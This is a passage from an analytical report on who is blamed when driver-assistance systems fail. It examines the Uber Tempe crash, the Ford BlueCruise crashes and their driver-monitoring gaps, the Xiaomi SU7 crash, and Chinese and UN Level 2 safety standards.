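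Her argument starts from a mismatch between control and responsibility. Designers, managers and regulators influence how an automated system behaves, but they do so in advance and out of sight. The operator is formally in charge and present when the system fails, so the public and the courts look to the operator first. If the machine worked as designed, the failure appears to be the operator's alone.

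Elish applies this to Air France 447, where headlines focused on the pilots even though Airbus knew that the speed probes iced up and had begun to replace them. In Tempe, the police chief told a reporter within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the operator. The NTSB had not yet reported that Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking.

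Elish does not think that the operator is blamed after every accident. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. Newspapers blamed the machine. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and the public learned of the accidents only after long inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. By this comparison, an operator is most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public, and when she could in principle have prevented it.

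The opposing case also begins with the last condition. Vasquez had to watch the road and brake for a person in it, as every driver must, and Uber had hired her to do so. She did not have to diagnose a fault or understand a confusing display. Her training had lasted at least three weeks and included practice with pedestrians who stepped into the road, and she knew that phones were forbidden. In a statement quoted by Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023), Maricopa County Attorney Rachel Mitchell said that "Getting behind the wheel of a car is a serious responsibility", whatever technology is available.

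This is a good argument against any claim that Vasquez was merely a scapegoat. She had far more control over the outcome than the technicians who operated the Therac-25, and probably more than the pilots of Flight 447. If the human tendency to get bored excused operators from watching the road, nobody could be hired to do that job.

But the reply does not explain why Uber was not prosecuted. Uber switched off the Volvo's braking, sent operators out alone, and left the recordings unwatched after catching 18 people with phones. It made none of these decisions under the time pressure of an emergency. Prosecutors may have had sound legal reasons for treating the company differently, since a crime usually requires proof of a particular state of mind or degree of negligence, but Polk's letter does not give any. Elish's idea is therefore more convincing about who faced the consequences than about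 whether Vasquez did anything wrong.

Blaming her also did little to prevent another crash. An employer that replaces an inattentive operator but still has people work alone on the same loop can expect some of them to be inattentive too.

### Changes to the operator's job

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it limited its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 mph. It left the Volvo's emergency braking on, after moving its own radars to another frequency and deciding which system's commands would take priority. Uber had therefore solved the technical problems that had justified switching the braking off within nine months of the crash.

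Uber also removed the one-second delay and let the system brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. The software now kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

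For the people in the car, the NTSB describes these changes:

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators in the car | One | Two, with the second also watching the road |
| Check on attention | Occasional review of recordings | A chime after several seconds of looking away, and a report to a supervisor |
| Longest time at the wheel | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |

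The chime would probably have interrupted many of Vasquez's long glances away from the road, and a supervisor who received a report of each one could have acted weeks earlier. The chime would help less when an operator sees a pedestrian and waits for the car to brake. In that case the restored emergency braking seems more valuable, because it works whether or not the operator has understood that the system has failed.

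In July 2018, Pennsylvania published guidance that called for a second operator, or extra training for a single one, in tests above 25 mph. The scheme was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had obtained permits by the time of the NTSB's report. All six used two operators. California required companies to have a permit and an operator who actively monitored the car.

The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and that a group of experts review the plan before any tests began. It also wanted the federal road safety regulator to require safety reports from developers and evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted such a report, while 62 held permits to test in California. In November 2019, Arizona still required no permit for a test car with an operator on board, so another company could have sent out a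 lone operator at 45 mph, as Uber had.

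## Ford BlueCruise, 2024: two crashes and the limits of driver monitoring

After the Tempe crash, Uber gave its test cars a chime that sounded when an operator looked away for several seconds. Many Level 2 cars sold to the public have a similar driver monitoring system, which uses a camera to track whether the driver is watching the road. Two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with such a system ran into stationary vehicles on American motorways, one in San Antonio on 24 February 2024 and the other in Philadelphia eight days later. Three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered, and the monitoring system rated the driver as attentive for the last five seconds before each crash.

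Both drivers were using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. This mode works at up to 80 mph (129 km/h) on motorways that Ford has approved and mapped in detail. The driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road. The NTSB concluded in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that both drivers had relied too much on the automation and that the driver monitoring had allowed them to do so.

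### How the car watches the driver

The Mach-E's camera sits on top of the steering column and points at the driver's face. Software uses the driver's eyes and head position to estimate where they are looking, and assigns their gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, instruments, central touchscreen, a side window or the footwell. Only gaze in the windscreen zone counts as watching the road.

When the gaze moves to any other zone, a timer starts. If the driver has not looked back at the road after five seconds, the car responds in stages:

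1. It shows a message among the instruments and sounds a chime. If the driver is already looking at the instruments, the message appears alone and the chime follows three seconds later.
2. It adds a continuous sound and a vibration.
3. It brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it cannot see the lane lines.

Ford designed the camera system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate feature detects drowsiness from irregular steering by the driver, so it does not work while BlueCruise is steering.

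### San Antonio: short glances that reset the timer

At 9:48 p.m. a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions on the touchscreen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane ahead. The NTSB could not determine why, but the Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), killing the Honda's driver. The Ford driver told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

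He had time to see more. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view from 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), a distance the Ford covered in 12 seconds. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. A Chevrolet driver estimated that she changed lanes to avoid it 5 to 15 seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that the Ford was not directly behind her, so her car did not hide the Honda until the last moment, unlike the lead car in the Volvo experiments. Still, it is hard to tell at night that a distant car is stationary. A driver has to judge this mainly from how fast the car appears to grow, and few people expect a stopped car on a quiet motorway.

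The system alerted the Ford driver 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it, each time because he had looked away for at least five seconds. The car also recorded his gaze during the last five seconds:

| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Touchscreen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Touchscreen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Touchscreen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five, but the system rated him as attentive because any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer to zero. His longest look at the touchscreen lasted 1.6 seconds, so the timer never came close to five seconds.

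Under this rule, a driver can look away from the road for most of a minute without triggering an alert. Suppose the driver looks at the touchscreen for 4.8 seconds, glances at the road for 0.2 seconds, and repeats this for a minute. Each glance resets the timer to zero, so the car never issues an alert. The driver has looked away for 57.6 seconds, or 96 per cent of the time. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, the car travels 160 metres during each look at the screen.

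People can sometimes spot a hazard in a very short glance, mostly when they expect one. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which half of the filmed road scenes contained a hazard, and people needed less than half a second of video to detect most of them. In another, only one scene in a hundred contained a hazard, and people who saw brief clips missed 57 per cent of sudden, obvious hazards. Stopped cars on a motorway are rarer still. How long a driver has looked away also matters. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007), drivers who had looked inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds on average to respond to a hazard and had no collisions. Those who had looked inside for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and crashed more often.

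The second alert came when the Honda was about 270 metres away and in plain view. In the takeover experiments, eight seconds was usually ample time for a first response. But those drivers knew from the signal that they had to take over, while this alert only reminded the driver to look up, and a short glance was enough to end it. An earlier alert might therefore have made little difference unless the system also required him to keep looking at the road.

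### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was travelling north in a Ford on Interstate 95, through roadworks where the speed limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) and pushed it into the Prius. The Prius driver, who was standing outside his car, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his, both died.

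The NTSB estimated from a later hospital test that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Her blood also contained the active ingredient of cannabis. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in April 2026, according to *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer* (Funk, 2026).

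The monitoring system alerted the driver 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, it recorded that she was looking at the windscreen and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But the one picture the camera took, two seconds before the impact, shows her left hand holding a dark, rectangular object, mostly outside the frame, at the top of the steering wheel. Her eyes are open, and her forearms seem to be resting on the wheel.

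NTSB investigators tested whether a phone held at the top of the steering wheel could cause the system to misread a driver's gaze. They seated a man in a parked Mach-E in the same posture and read the system's output as he looked at different points. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone, the system assigned his gaze to the instruments. When he held a phone there and looked at it, the system assigned his gaze to the windscreen, whether the phone was upright or sideways. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot detect an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. It can estimate the direction of the driver's gaze, but a phone held there lies in the same direction as the road behind it.

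The test shows that she could have used a phone without triggering an alert, but it does not prove that she did. Investigators never gained access to the phone. The network's records show no call or text message at the time of the crash, but they would not show app use. Alcohol is another possible explanation, because a drunk driver may look at the road and fail to react. In the Volvo experiments, even sober drivers watched an obstacle and did not act in time. A system that could perfectly tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone would still not detect either kind of failure to react.

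Her speed also shortened the time available to react. The road curved, so the Elantra was in clear view from only about 524 feet (160 metres) away. At 71 mph that gave her about five seconds, while at the speed limit she would have had nearly eight. A car ahead of her, which swerved around the stopped vehicles and crashed into the barriers, may have blocked her view for part of that time. The NTSB could not determine how long because her car had saved only two seconds of data on the traffic ahead.

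### Why the cars did not brake

Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control, which sets the car's speed under BlueCruise, is designed to ignore any vehicle that its sensors have not detected moving. At that speed the car has to identify objects from far away, and Ford was worried that it would mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and brake suddenly in traffic. The speed limit at the San Antonio crash site was 70 mph, so a driver could obey the law and still be going too fast for the system to respond to such a vehicle. A driver might reasonably expect a car that slows down for traffic to slow down for a stopped car, and the owner's manual contains general warnings about the cruise control but does not mention this limitation.

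Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, stayed on in both cars. It brakes only when combined camera and radar data indicate a hazard at the highest of six confidence levels. In Philadelphia, the combined data first showed the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, 15 metres away, at the lowest level. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help even if the driver heard it. Data on what the San Antonio car detected are missing, but it did not request braking either.

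Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect the current generation of these systems to recognise a stationary vehicle at night at motorway speed. The Mach-E had done well in official braking tests, but at much lower speeds. The US government and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, tested braking for a stopped car at up to 25 mph. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings, tested it at up to about 50 mph.

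From September 2029, a new US standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, in darkness as well as daylight, and at least to begin braking at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated how this could have changed the San Antonio crash. A car that can just stop from 62 mph has to start braking about 146 feet (45 metres) before the obstacle. If a car travelling at 74 mph starts braking at the same distance, it hits the obstacle at about 39 mph rather than 74 mph. According to a study of past rear-end crashes, this reduces the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The benefit is not guaranteed, because above 62 mph the standard does not specify how much the car must slow down.

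The NTSB also criticised settings that gave drivers too much freedom. Drivers could use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off, although neither driver in these crashes had done so. The Mach-E also had a function that reads speed limits and adjusts the cruising speed, but BlueCruise did not require it, and drivers could set it to allow 20 mph above the limit. The Philadelphia car was going faster than that setting would have allowed in the roadworks, where the limit was 45 mph, so the NTSB inferred that the function was off. Switching it on would have prevented the worst of the speeding, but the car could still have approached the Elantra at 65 mph. BlueCruise made no allowance for roadworks as long as the lanes were wide enough and clearly marked. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the car's safety systems would have been more likely to warn the driver earlier or reduce the force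 of the crash.

### Missing crash data

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when an employee saw the driver's post in an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when the NTSB asked about it. Ford's cars send the company data about BlueCruise, but not about whether the airbags have gone off.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator, depends on manufacturers to report crashes involving Level 2 systems such as BlueCruise. Since 2021, it has required a report if the system was in use within 30 seconds of a crash that involved a death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, a vehicle being towed away, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. By the end of 2025, Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports, about 85 per cent of the total. Ford had submitted 35, and nine other manufacturers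 had submitted fewer than ten each.

Most of Tesla's reports began with data that the cars had sent to the company automatically, whereas most other manufacturers have to learn of crashes some other way, so Tesla's cars are not necessarily that much more dangerous. Among major manufacturers other than Tesla, more than half of new cars from the 2023 model year could steer and control their speed at the same time, so the NTSB thinks that many crashes go unreported. Ford has fitted BlueCruise to 2.5 million vehicles, which have driven more than 500 million motorway miles with it, according to CBT News, but nobody can calculate a reliable crash rate from that distance without a complete count of crashes.

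The cars' records had gaps too. In San Antonio, the computer that runs BlueCruise saved no data about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the cause, but police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards. Investigators needed Ford's help and special tools to read the data from both cars, and without them the police could not have established whether BlueCruise was on. The European Union requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems before a crash. NHTSA had planned to consider similar requirements for Level 2 cars but dropped the plan in 2025.

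### The recommendations and Ford's reply

In April 2026 the NTSB (2026) sent its recommendations to Ford, NHTSA and the US Department of Transportation, and asked each to respond within 90 days. It wants Ford to change its new cars so that they:

- add up short looks away from the road over a longer period and warn the driver about them;
- distinguish a driver who is watching the road from one who is looking at a phone in front of it;
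- time their alerts to keep the driver's eyes off the road as briefly as possible;
- keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit speeding according to the road, the traffic and what the system can handle.

The NTSB asked NHTSA to require the same kind of monitoring in all new Level 2 cars, as well as better crash recording and automatic crash reports to the manufacturer. It also repeated an earlier request for technology that stops or limits a car when the driver is drunk. Congress had ordered a rule on this technology by November 2024, but NHTSA was still analysing public comments in 2026. The technology might have prevented the Philadelphia crash whether or not the driver was using a phone. The NTSB also asked the transport department to write guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that match what a system can do.

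The NTSB cannot enforce any of this, but NHTSA can order changes. NHTSA had three open investigations into BlueCruise when the NTSB announced its findings, according to Shepardson (Reuters).

Ford promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration". In a statement quoted by Noble in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*, the company also said that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol had been a key factor. Ford pointed out that BlueCruise 1.4 and later versions already require emergency braking to be on.

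The statement about equipment is accurate in a narrow sense, because BlueCruise did what Ford had designed it to do. SAE International likewise does not count an inherent limit of a Level 2 system as a failure. But the criticism was about the design, which the statement does not address. Alcohol explains much less about the San Antonio crash than about the Philadelphia one. Police found no sign that the Ford driver in San Antonio had been drinking, although the driver of the car he hit was drunk.

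Ford also maintained that how emergency braking and speed control worked was not a factor in either crash. The NTSB's findings contradict this. They list the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing cause in San Antonio, and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise as one in Philadelphia. According to Shepardson, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said both crashes would still have happened with the updated BlueCruise.

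### Whether monitoring works

Some of the faults have known remedies. Euro NCAP's current criteria for a top rating, as the NTSB summarises them, require more than the system in the two Fords provided on every point that mattered in the crashes.

| | Ford's system in the 2022 cars | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected when they add up to 10 seconds within 30 |
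| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the upper part of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

The IIHS has tested driver monitoring in Level 2 cars since 2024. It checks how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether the system detects a phone-shaped object in the driver's hand, and whether a driver can fool the system, for example by hanging a weight on the wheel. The United States has no federal standard for any of this. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

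The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. If he had kept alternating between 1.6 seconds on the screen and 0.4 seconds on the road, Ford's system would never have alerted him, whereas a system using criteria that count short looks would have reached its ten-second limit after about 12 seconds.

Stricter criteria can still let a driver look away most of the time. Suppose a driver looks away four times for 2.25 seconds, with half a second on the road between each look, and then watches the road for two seconds. If those two seconds reset the count to zero, she can repeat the sequence indefinitely, looking away for 9 of every 12.5 seconds, or 72 per cent of the time. This is better than 96 per cent, mainly because she regularly gets two full seconds to notice a stopped car, but it is still far from the constant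 supervision that Level 2 requires.

Drivers also adapt to the systems they use. A study cited by the NTSB (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) followed drivers in everyday traffic to see how they adjusted to attention safeguards over time. With a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel, drivers received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 60 mph. Warnings this frequent may become routine prompts to touch the wheel and carry on. The Philadelphia driver may have adapted differently, as the NTSB thinks she probably held her phone where she did to avoid alerts.

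In an earlier IIHS survey, owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and believed this was safer than doing them while driving by hand. Depending on the make, between 12 and 52 per cent were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. A field study found that drivers did other things more with a newer system that could steer for longer without interruption than with an older one from the same manufacturer. A better system can therefore make monitoring harder, as Bainbridge predicted.

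The IIHS has also studied whether Level 2 systems reduce crashes. Cicchino (2024) compared Nissans and BMWs that had these systems with the same or similar models that had only safety features such as emergency braking, and found that the Level 2 cars did not have lower crash rates. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, before BlueCruise existed, so the study cannot show what modern camera monitoring achieves. It does weaken the argument that drivers should accept some inattention in return for a safer car, because the established safety benefit comes from emergency braking, which works without Level 2.

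Investigators wanted cameras because of the history of Tesla's Autopilot, another Level 2 system, which used to infer attention from the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. In a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was on. Before a crash in Mountain View, California, in 2018, the driver was playing a game on his phone. The NTSB urged six manufacturers that monitored drivers only through the steering wheel to find a better method. In December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall 2 million vehicles to add safeguards to Autopilot, as Shepardson recounts.

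Ford's camera was an advance by that standard because it at least measured where the driver was looking. The IIHS and Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other Level 2 systems. The two crashes therefore involved one of the better systems of its time, but they cannot show how often its monitoring fails or how many crashes it has prevented.

Because warnings have only a limited effect, the NTSB prefers systems designed to keep drivers involved. It cites work by Fuchs and colleagues (2024) on shared control in Level 2 cars. These cars keep less precisely to the middle of the lane, and drivers who can feel this imperfection stay more engaged. But only systems that require hands on the wheel offer this benefit, so Ford could not provide it without giving up the hands-free driving that BlueCruise subscribers pay for.

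## Xiaomi SU7, 2025: a handover seconds before impact

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling on an expressway in Anhui province, eastern China. Unlike the two Fords, which hit stationary vehicles without braking, it detected the obstacle ahead, warned its driver and began to slow down. She took over about a second later, but the car still hit a concrete barrier and caught fire. All three people in it, university students, died.

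The SU7 was the first car from Xiaomi, a company better known for smartphones. The driver was using Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 system that controls speed, changes lanes and follows motorway ramps but requires the driver to watch the road. Roadworks had closed part of the expressway, and Xiaomi said traffic had to cross into an oncoming lane.

### The log that Xiaomi released

Within days of the crash, Xiaomi published part of the car's data. The table combines times from that data with accounts from KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* and Lew's *Xiaomi shares fall after reports of deadly SU7 car crash* (2025).

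| Time | What the log records |
|---|---|
| Less than 20 minutes before the crash | The driver switched the assistance on |
| During the drive | The car issued alerts for mild distraction and for hands off the wheel |
| Last eight minutes | No further alerts, with the car travelling at 116 km/h |
| 22:44:24 | The car warned of an obstacle and began to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver took over, turned the steering wheel 22 degrees to the left and pressed the brake to 31 per cent |
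| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hit the barrier. The last confirmed speed was 97 km/h |

This account comes from Xiaomi, which has an interest in how people explain the crash, and it covers only the data the company chose to publish. Shen, in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*, reported that Tongling had set up a special team to investigate, but no official finding appears to be public. Caixin Global's *Fatal Xiaomi EV Crash Raises Questions Over Door Handle Safety* (2026) deals mainly with a different SU7 crash, in October 2025, in which the doors failed to open after a power failure and the driver burned to death. It mentions reports of the same door problem in the Tongling crash, so the late handover may not be the only reason that nobody survived.

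### How far away the barrier was

The published log doesn't include the distance to the barrier, but its times and speeds allow an estimate. If the car was still travelling at 116 km/h (32.2 m/s) when the driver took over and slowed evenly to 97 km/h (26.9 m/s) at impact, its average speed was 29.6 m/s. The barrier would have been about 30 metres away when the driver took over if the impact came one second later, and about 90 metres away if it came three seconds later.

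Full braking on a dry road slows a car by roughly 8 m/s². The distance needed to stop from 116 km/h is therefore

32.2² / (2 × 8) = 65 m

| Time from takeover to impact | Distance to the barrier at takeover | Result of full braking at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 30 m | Impact at about 85 km/h |
| 2 s | 59 m | Impact at about 35 km/h |
| 3 s | 89 m | Car stops 24 m before the barrier |

According to KrASIA, the barrier may have been 60 to 130 metres away when the system registered it. The estimate in the table agrees with this once the 32 metres the car covered between the warning and the takeover are added. Both figures depend on Xiaomi's log, so their agreement does not confirm that the log is right.

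The true range could be wider, because the log records times in whole seconds. If it drops the fractions, events logged one second apart may have happened almost together or almost two seconds apart. The time from takeover to impact could then be anything from a fraction of a second to nearly four seconds. Each second of uncertainty corresponds to 32 metres of travel, about half the distance needed to stop, so the log is too imprecise to show whether the driver could have avoided the barrier after she took over. Recording times to a tenth of a second would reduce the uncertainty to about 3 metres.

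Even with an exact log, investigators could answer only part of the question. A driver who saw the roadworks from 300 metres away would have had nine seconds to slow down, without waiting for a warning. To judge whether this driver could have done so, investigators would need to know how the roadworks were signed and lit, when the barrier came into view and where she was looking, none of which they can learn from an alert about her hands eight minutes earlier.

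The driver responded within two seconds of the car's warning, faster than the 2.7 seconds that drivers in takeover experiments needed on average for a first response. Whether she did the right thing is less clear. KrASIA reports that hard braking typically means pressing the brake to about 60 per cent, roughly twice as far as she did. She steered left, presumably towards the diversion, since Chinese traffic keeps to the right. An engineer told KrASIA that turning the wheel that far at such a speed could easily make a rear-wheel-drive car skid.

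Photographs show that the car's front right corner hit the barrier, so the car had partly cleared it. The SU7 had earned the highest rating in a similar crash test at 64 km/h, but a car at 97 km/h has 2.3 times as much kinetic energy.

### Why the warning came so late

The standard SU7 had eleven cameras, one radar and twelve short-range ultrasonic sensors. It had no lidar, which measures distance with laser light and would have helped it detect the barrier earlier. An industry source told KrASIA that such camera-based systems can detect objects up to about 100 metres away on a motorway, but become much less reliable beyond 60. At 116 km/h, a car covers 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 100 metres in 3.1.

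Such sensors could therefore be expected to give about two to four seconds' warning before impact at that speed. TechNode pointed to Chinese guidelines from 2024 that suggested at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver's takeover. The SU7 would have had to detect the barrier more than 320 metres away to give that much notice. A lower speed or longer-range sensors could have given the driver more time, which a louder alarm or a better message could not have done.

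The car could also have braked harder before the driver acted. If it had braked at 8 m/s² from the moment of the warning, it would have hit the barrier at about 25 km/h in the shortest of the three cases in the table and stopped before reaching it in the other two. The assistance system only began to slow the car, and automatic emergency braking apparently did not engage.

Xiaomi had advertised emergency braking that could stop the car for another vehicle from speeds of up to 135 km/h. TechNode reports that the function did not respond to barriers, guardrails or traffic cones, because braking for them could cause false alarms. Uber and Ford had made similar compromises, and all these designs relied on the driver to brake when the system did not.

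### Responsibility at the moment of impact

According to Xiaomi's log, a person was driving the SU7 when it hit the barrier. That would also be true if the driver had taken over 30 metres from the barrier, when full braking could no longer have prevented a violent crash. A handover can therefore give a driver control too late for her to do anything useful with it.

The driver remained legally responsible throughout. TechNode notes that she can be held liable because all the assistance systems then available in China were at Level 2 or below. Ge (2025), in *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation*, went further and attributed the crash to her improper use of the system, although the investigators had published no such conclusion. This is a good example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which the person nearest to a failure absorbs the blame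 for it.

There is still a reasonable case for holding the driver responsible, because she chose to switch the system on and her best chance of avoiding the barrier probably came before the warning, when she should have been watching for roadworks. But that case depends on her having failed to act on something she could have seen, which nobody has established. Her braking and steering in the last seconds are weak evidence of fault, because the time may have been too short for any driver. Holding her responsible also leaves open whether Xiaomi should have let the system run at 116 km/h when it could not reliably detect a barrier within its own stopping distance. TechNode reports that Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, promised the company would take responsibility for the accident, which is a public commitment and not a finding of fault.

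### What drivers are led to expect

The driver's mother told a Chinese news outlet quoted by KrASIA that she had warned her daughter against relying on the car. Her daughter had often assured her that its smart driving was "convenient and safe". "She told me the technology was proven," the mother said.

The way these systems were sold encouraged the daughter to think so. Chinese car makers were marketing "smart driving" as a mainstream feature and a sign of status, and motorway navigation was available in cars costing less than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The name Navigate on Autopilot describes what the system does but leaves out the driver's role. Xiaomi's manual listed objects that the collision warning might miss, including construction materials, but an engineer told KrASIA that most drivers do not remember such lists on the road. Engineers who worked on these systems said they avoided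 using them at night.

A grieving mother's account of one driver cannot show that advertising caused the crash. The Volvo experiments suggest that drivers can expect too much of a car even without advertising. After half an hour of smooth driving, some people expected the car to avoid an obstacle, although their training had told them it would not. A misleading name probably does most harm before the first drive, because the smooth trips that follow then seem to confirm it. Stricter rules on names cost little and are worth having, but they cannot undo what an owner learns from months of driving without a problem.

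### China's mandatory standard

China approved its first mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, in June 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers both the simpler systems, which keep to one lane or change lanes at the driver's command, and those that follow a navigation route, like Xiaomi's. *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* (Li, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of new passenger cars sold in China in 2026 had a Level 2 system, and more than 30 per cent could follow a navigation route.

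A Chinese summary of the final text, 太原新闻网's *组合驾驶辅助系统有了明确安全规范* (2026), explains that drivers must complete training before they use the system, then keep their hands on the wheel and eyes on the road. If they don't, the system will prompt them to hold the wheel or look back at the road, or order them to take control at once.

The detailed figures come from the September 2025 draft, which China's automotive standards committee explained in its notes, 全国汽车标准化技术委员会's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025). The table shows the longest delay the draft allowed at each stage.

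| Stage | Hands off the wheel, eyes on the road | Eyes off the road, hands on the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | After 10 s | After 5 s |
| Stronger prompt | 10 s later | 3 s later |
| Order to take control at once | Not specified | 5 s later |
| Car begins its own stopping manoeuvre | 10 s later | 10 s later |
| Total | 30 s | 23 s |

The manufacturer decides whether the stopping manoeuvre ends in the car's own lane, in another lane or on the hard shoulder. A navigation system that can propose or start lane changes by itself must also be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre on motorways, which gives the car a better chance of getting out of the traffic.

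After one such manoeuvre, the driver is locked out of the system for at least 30 minutes. The same lockout applies after two orders to take control, issued when a driver keeps looking away, or after three of the stronger prompts within half an hour. This gives drivers a reason to respond beyond silencing an alarm.

These rules would probably have made little difference in Tongling. KrASIA describes the earlier alerts as minor, and only stronger ones count towards the draft's lockout. When a driver looks away, 23 seconds may pass before the car starts to stop, and at 116 km/h it travels about 740 metres in that time. Graded warnings help when a driver is inattentive for a long time, such as after falling asleep, but they are far too slow for a barrier that the sensors detect 100 metres away.

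The draft's track tests are more relevant to the problem. A navigation system must handle roadworks by day and, if it works in the dark, by night. One of the night tests includes a diversion. In the main roadworks test, the car must avoid a collision at the highest speed its driver can set, though it may use emergency braking. If that speed is 120 km/h, the car needs about 69 metres to stop at 8 m/s², so it must detect the roadworks from farther away than that or steer around them. A manufacturer whose sensors are not good enough can pass by lowering the maximum speed, which would also be an improvement.

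One successful run per test is weak evidence of reliability, and a real construction site may look quite different from the one on the track. The draft partly makes up for this with 72 hours of driving on each type of road the system is meant for and checks of the manufacturer's own safety analysis.

Other clauses would have been relevant in earlier cases. The Level 2 system must not suppress emergency braking that is already under way, and drivers may not preset it to exceed the speed limit, as they could in Ford's cars.

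The training requirement is harder to assess. Each time the car starts, it must check by biometrics or an account login that the driver has completed the training, and at least every 30 days the driver must confirm having read the instructions. This ensures that drivers have seen the information once, but the drivers Volvo had trained for half an hour crashed about as often as those who had read two pages.

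The standard also requires cars to record data for crash investigations. It specifies what they must store, how investigators can read it and how well the recorder must survive a crash. After the Tongling crash, the public had to rely on the data the manufacturer chose to release. The committee's timetable gave manufacturers until January 2028 to fit the recorders in newly approved models and until January 2029 in models already approved. Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard* indicates that the April 2026 version kept the same phased timetable.

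Companies whose cars must meet the standard helped write it. Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026) names Xiaomi, BYD, Tesla and an affiliate of Huawei among the drafters. These companies know best what the technology can do, but they have an interest in requirements that their next models can already meet.

### UN Regulation 171 and manoeuvres the car starts itself

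China based much of its standard on the international rules for Level 2, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe administers and the European Union uses to approve cars. The warning times in the two are the same. The standards committee, 全国汽车标准化技术委员会, lists these differences from its draft:

| | UN Regulation 171 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
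| Driving with hands off the wheel | Allowed on motorways at up to 130 km/h | Not allowed |
| Check that the driver has had training | None | At every start |
| Regular confirmation of the instructions | Only for lane changes that the car starts itself | For all the systems covered |
| Recording of crash data in the car | No specific rules | Required |

The regulation's introduction acknowledges that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and the less they will supervise it. It also notes that driver monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver's mind is wandering, and that no approval authority can guarantee that drivers understand the material they receive. On marketing, it states that manufacturers should not use terms that national authorities have found misleading, so a name becomes a problem only after an authority has objected to it.

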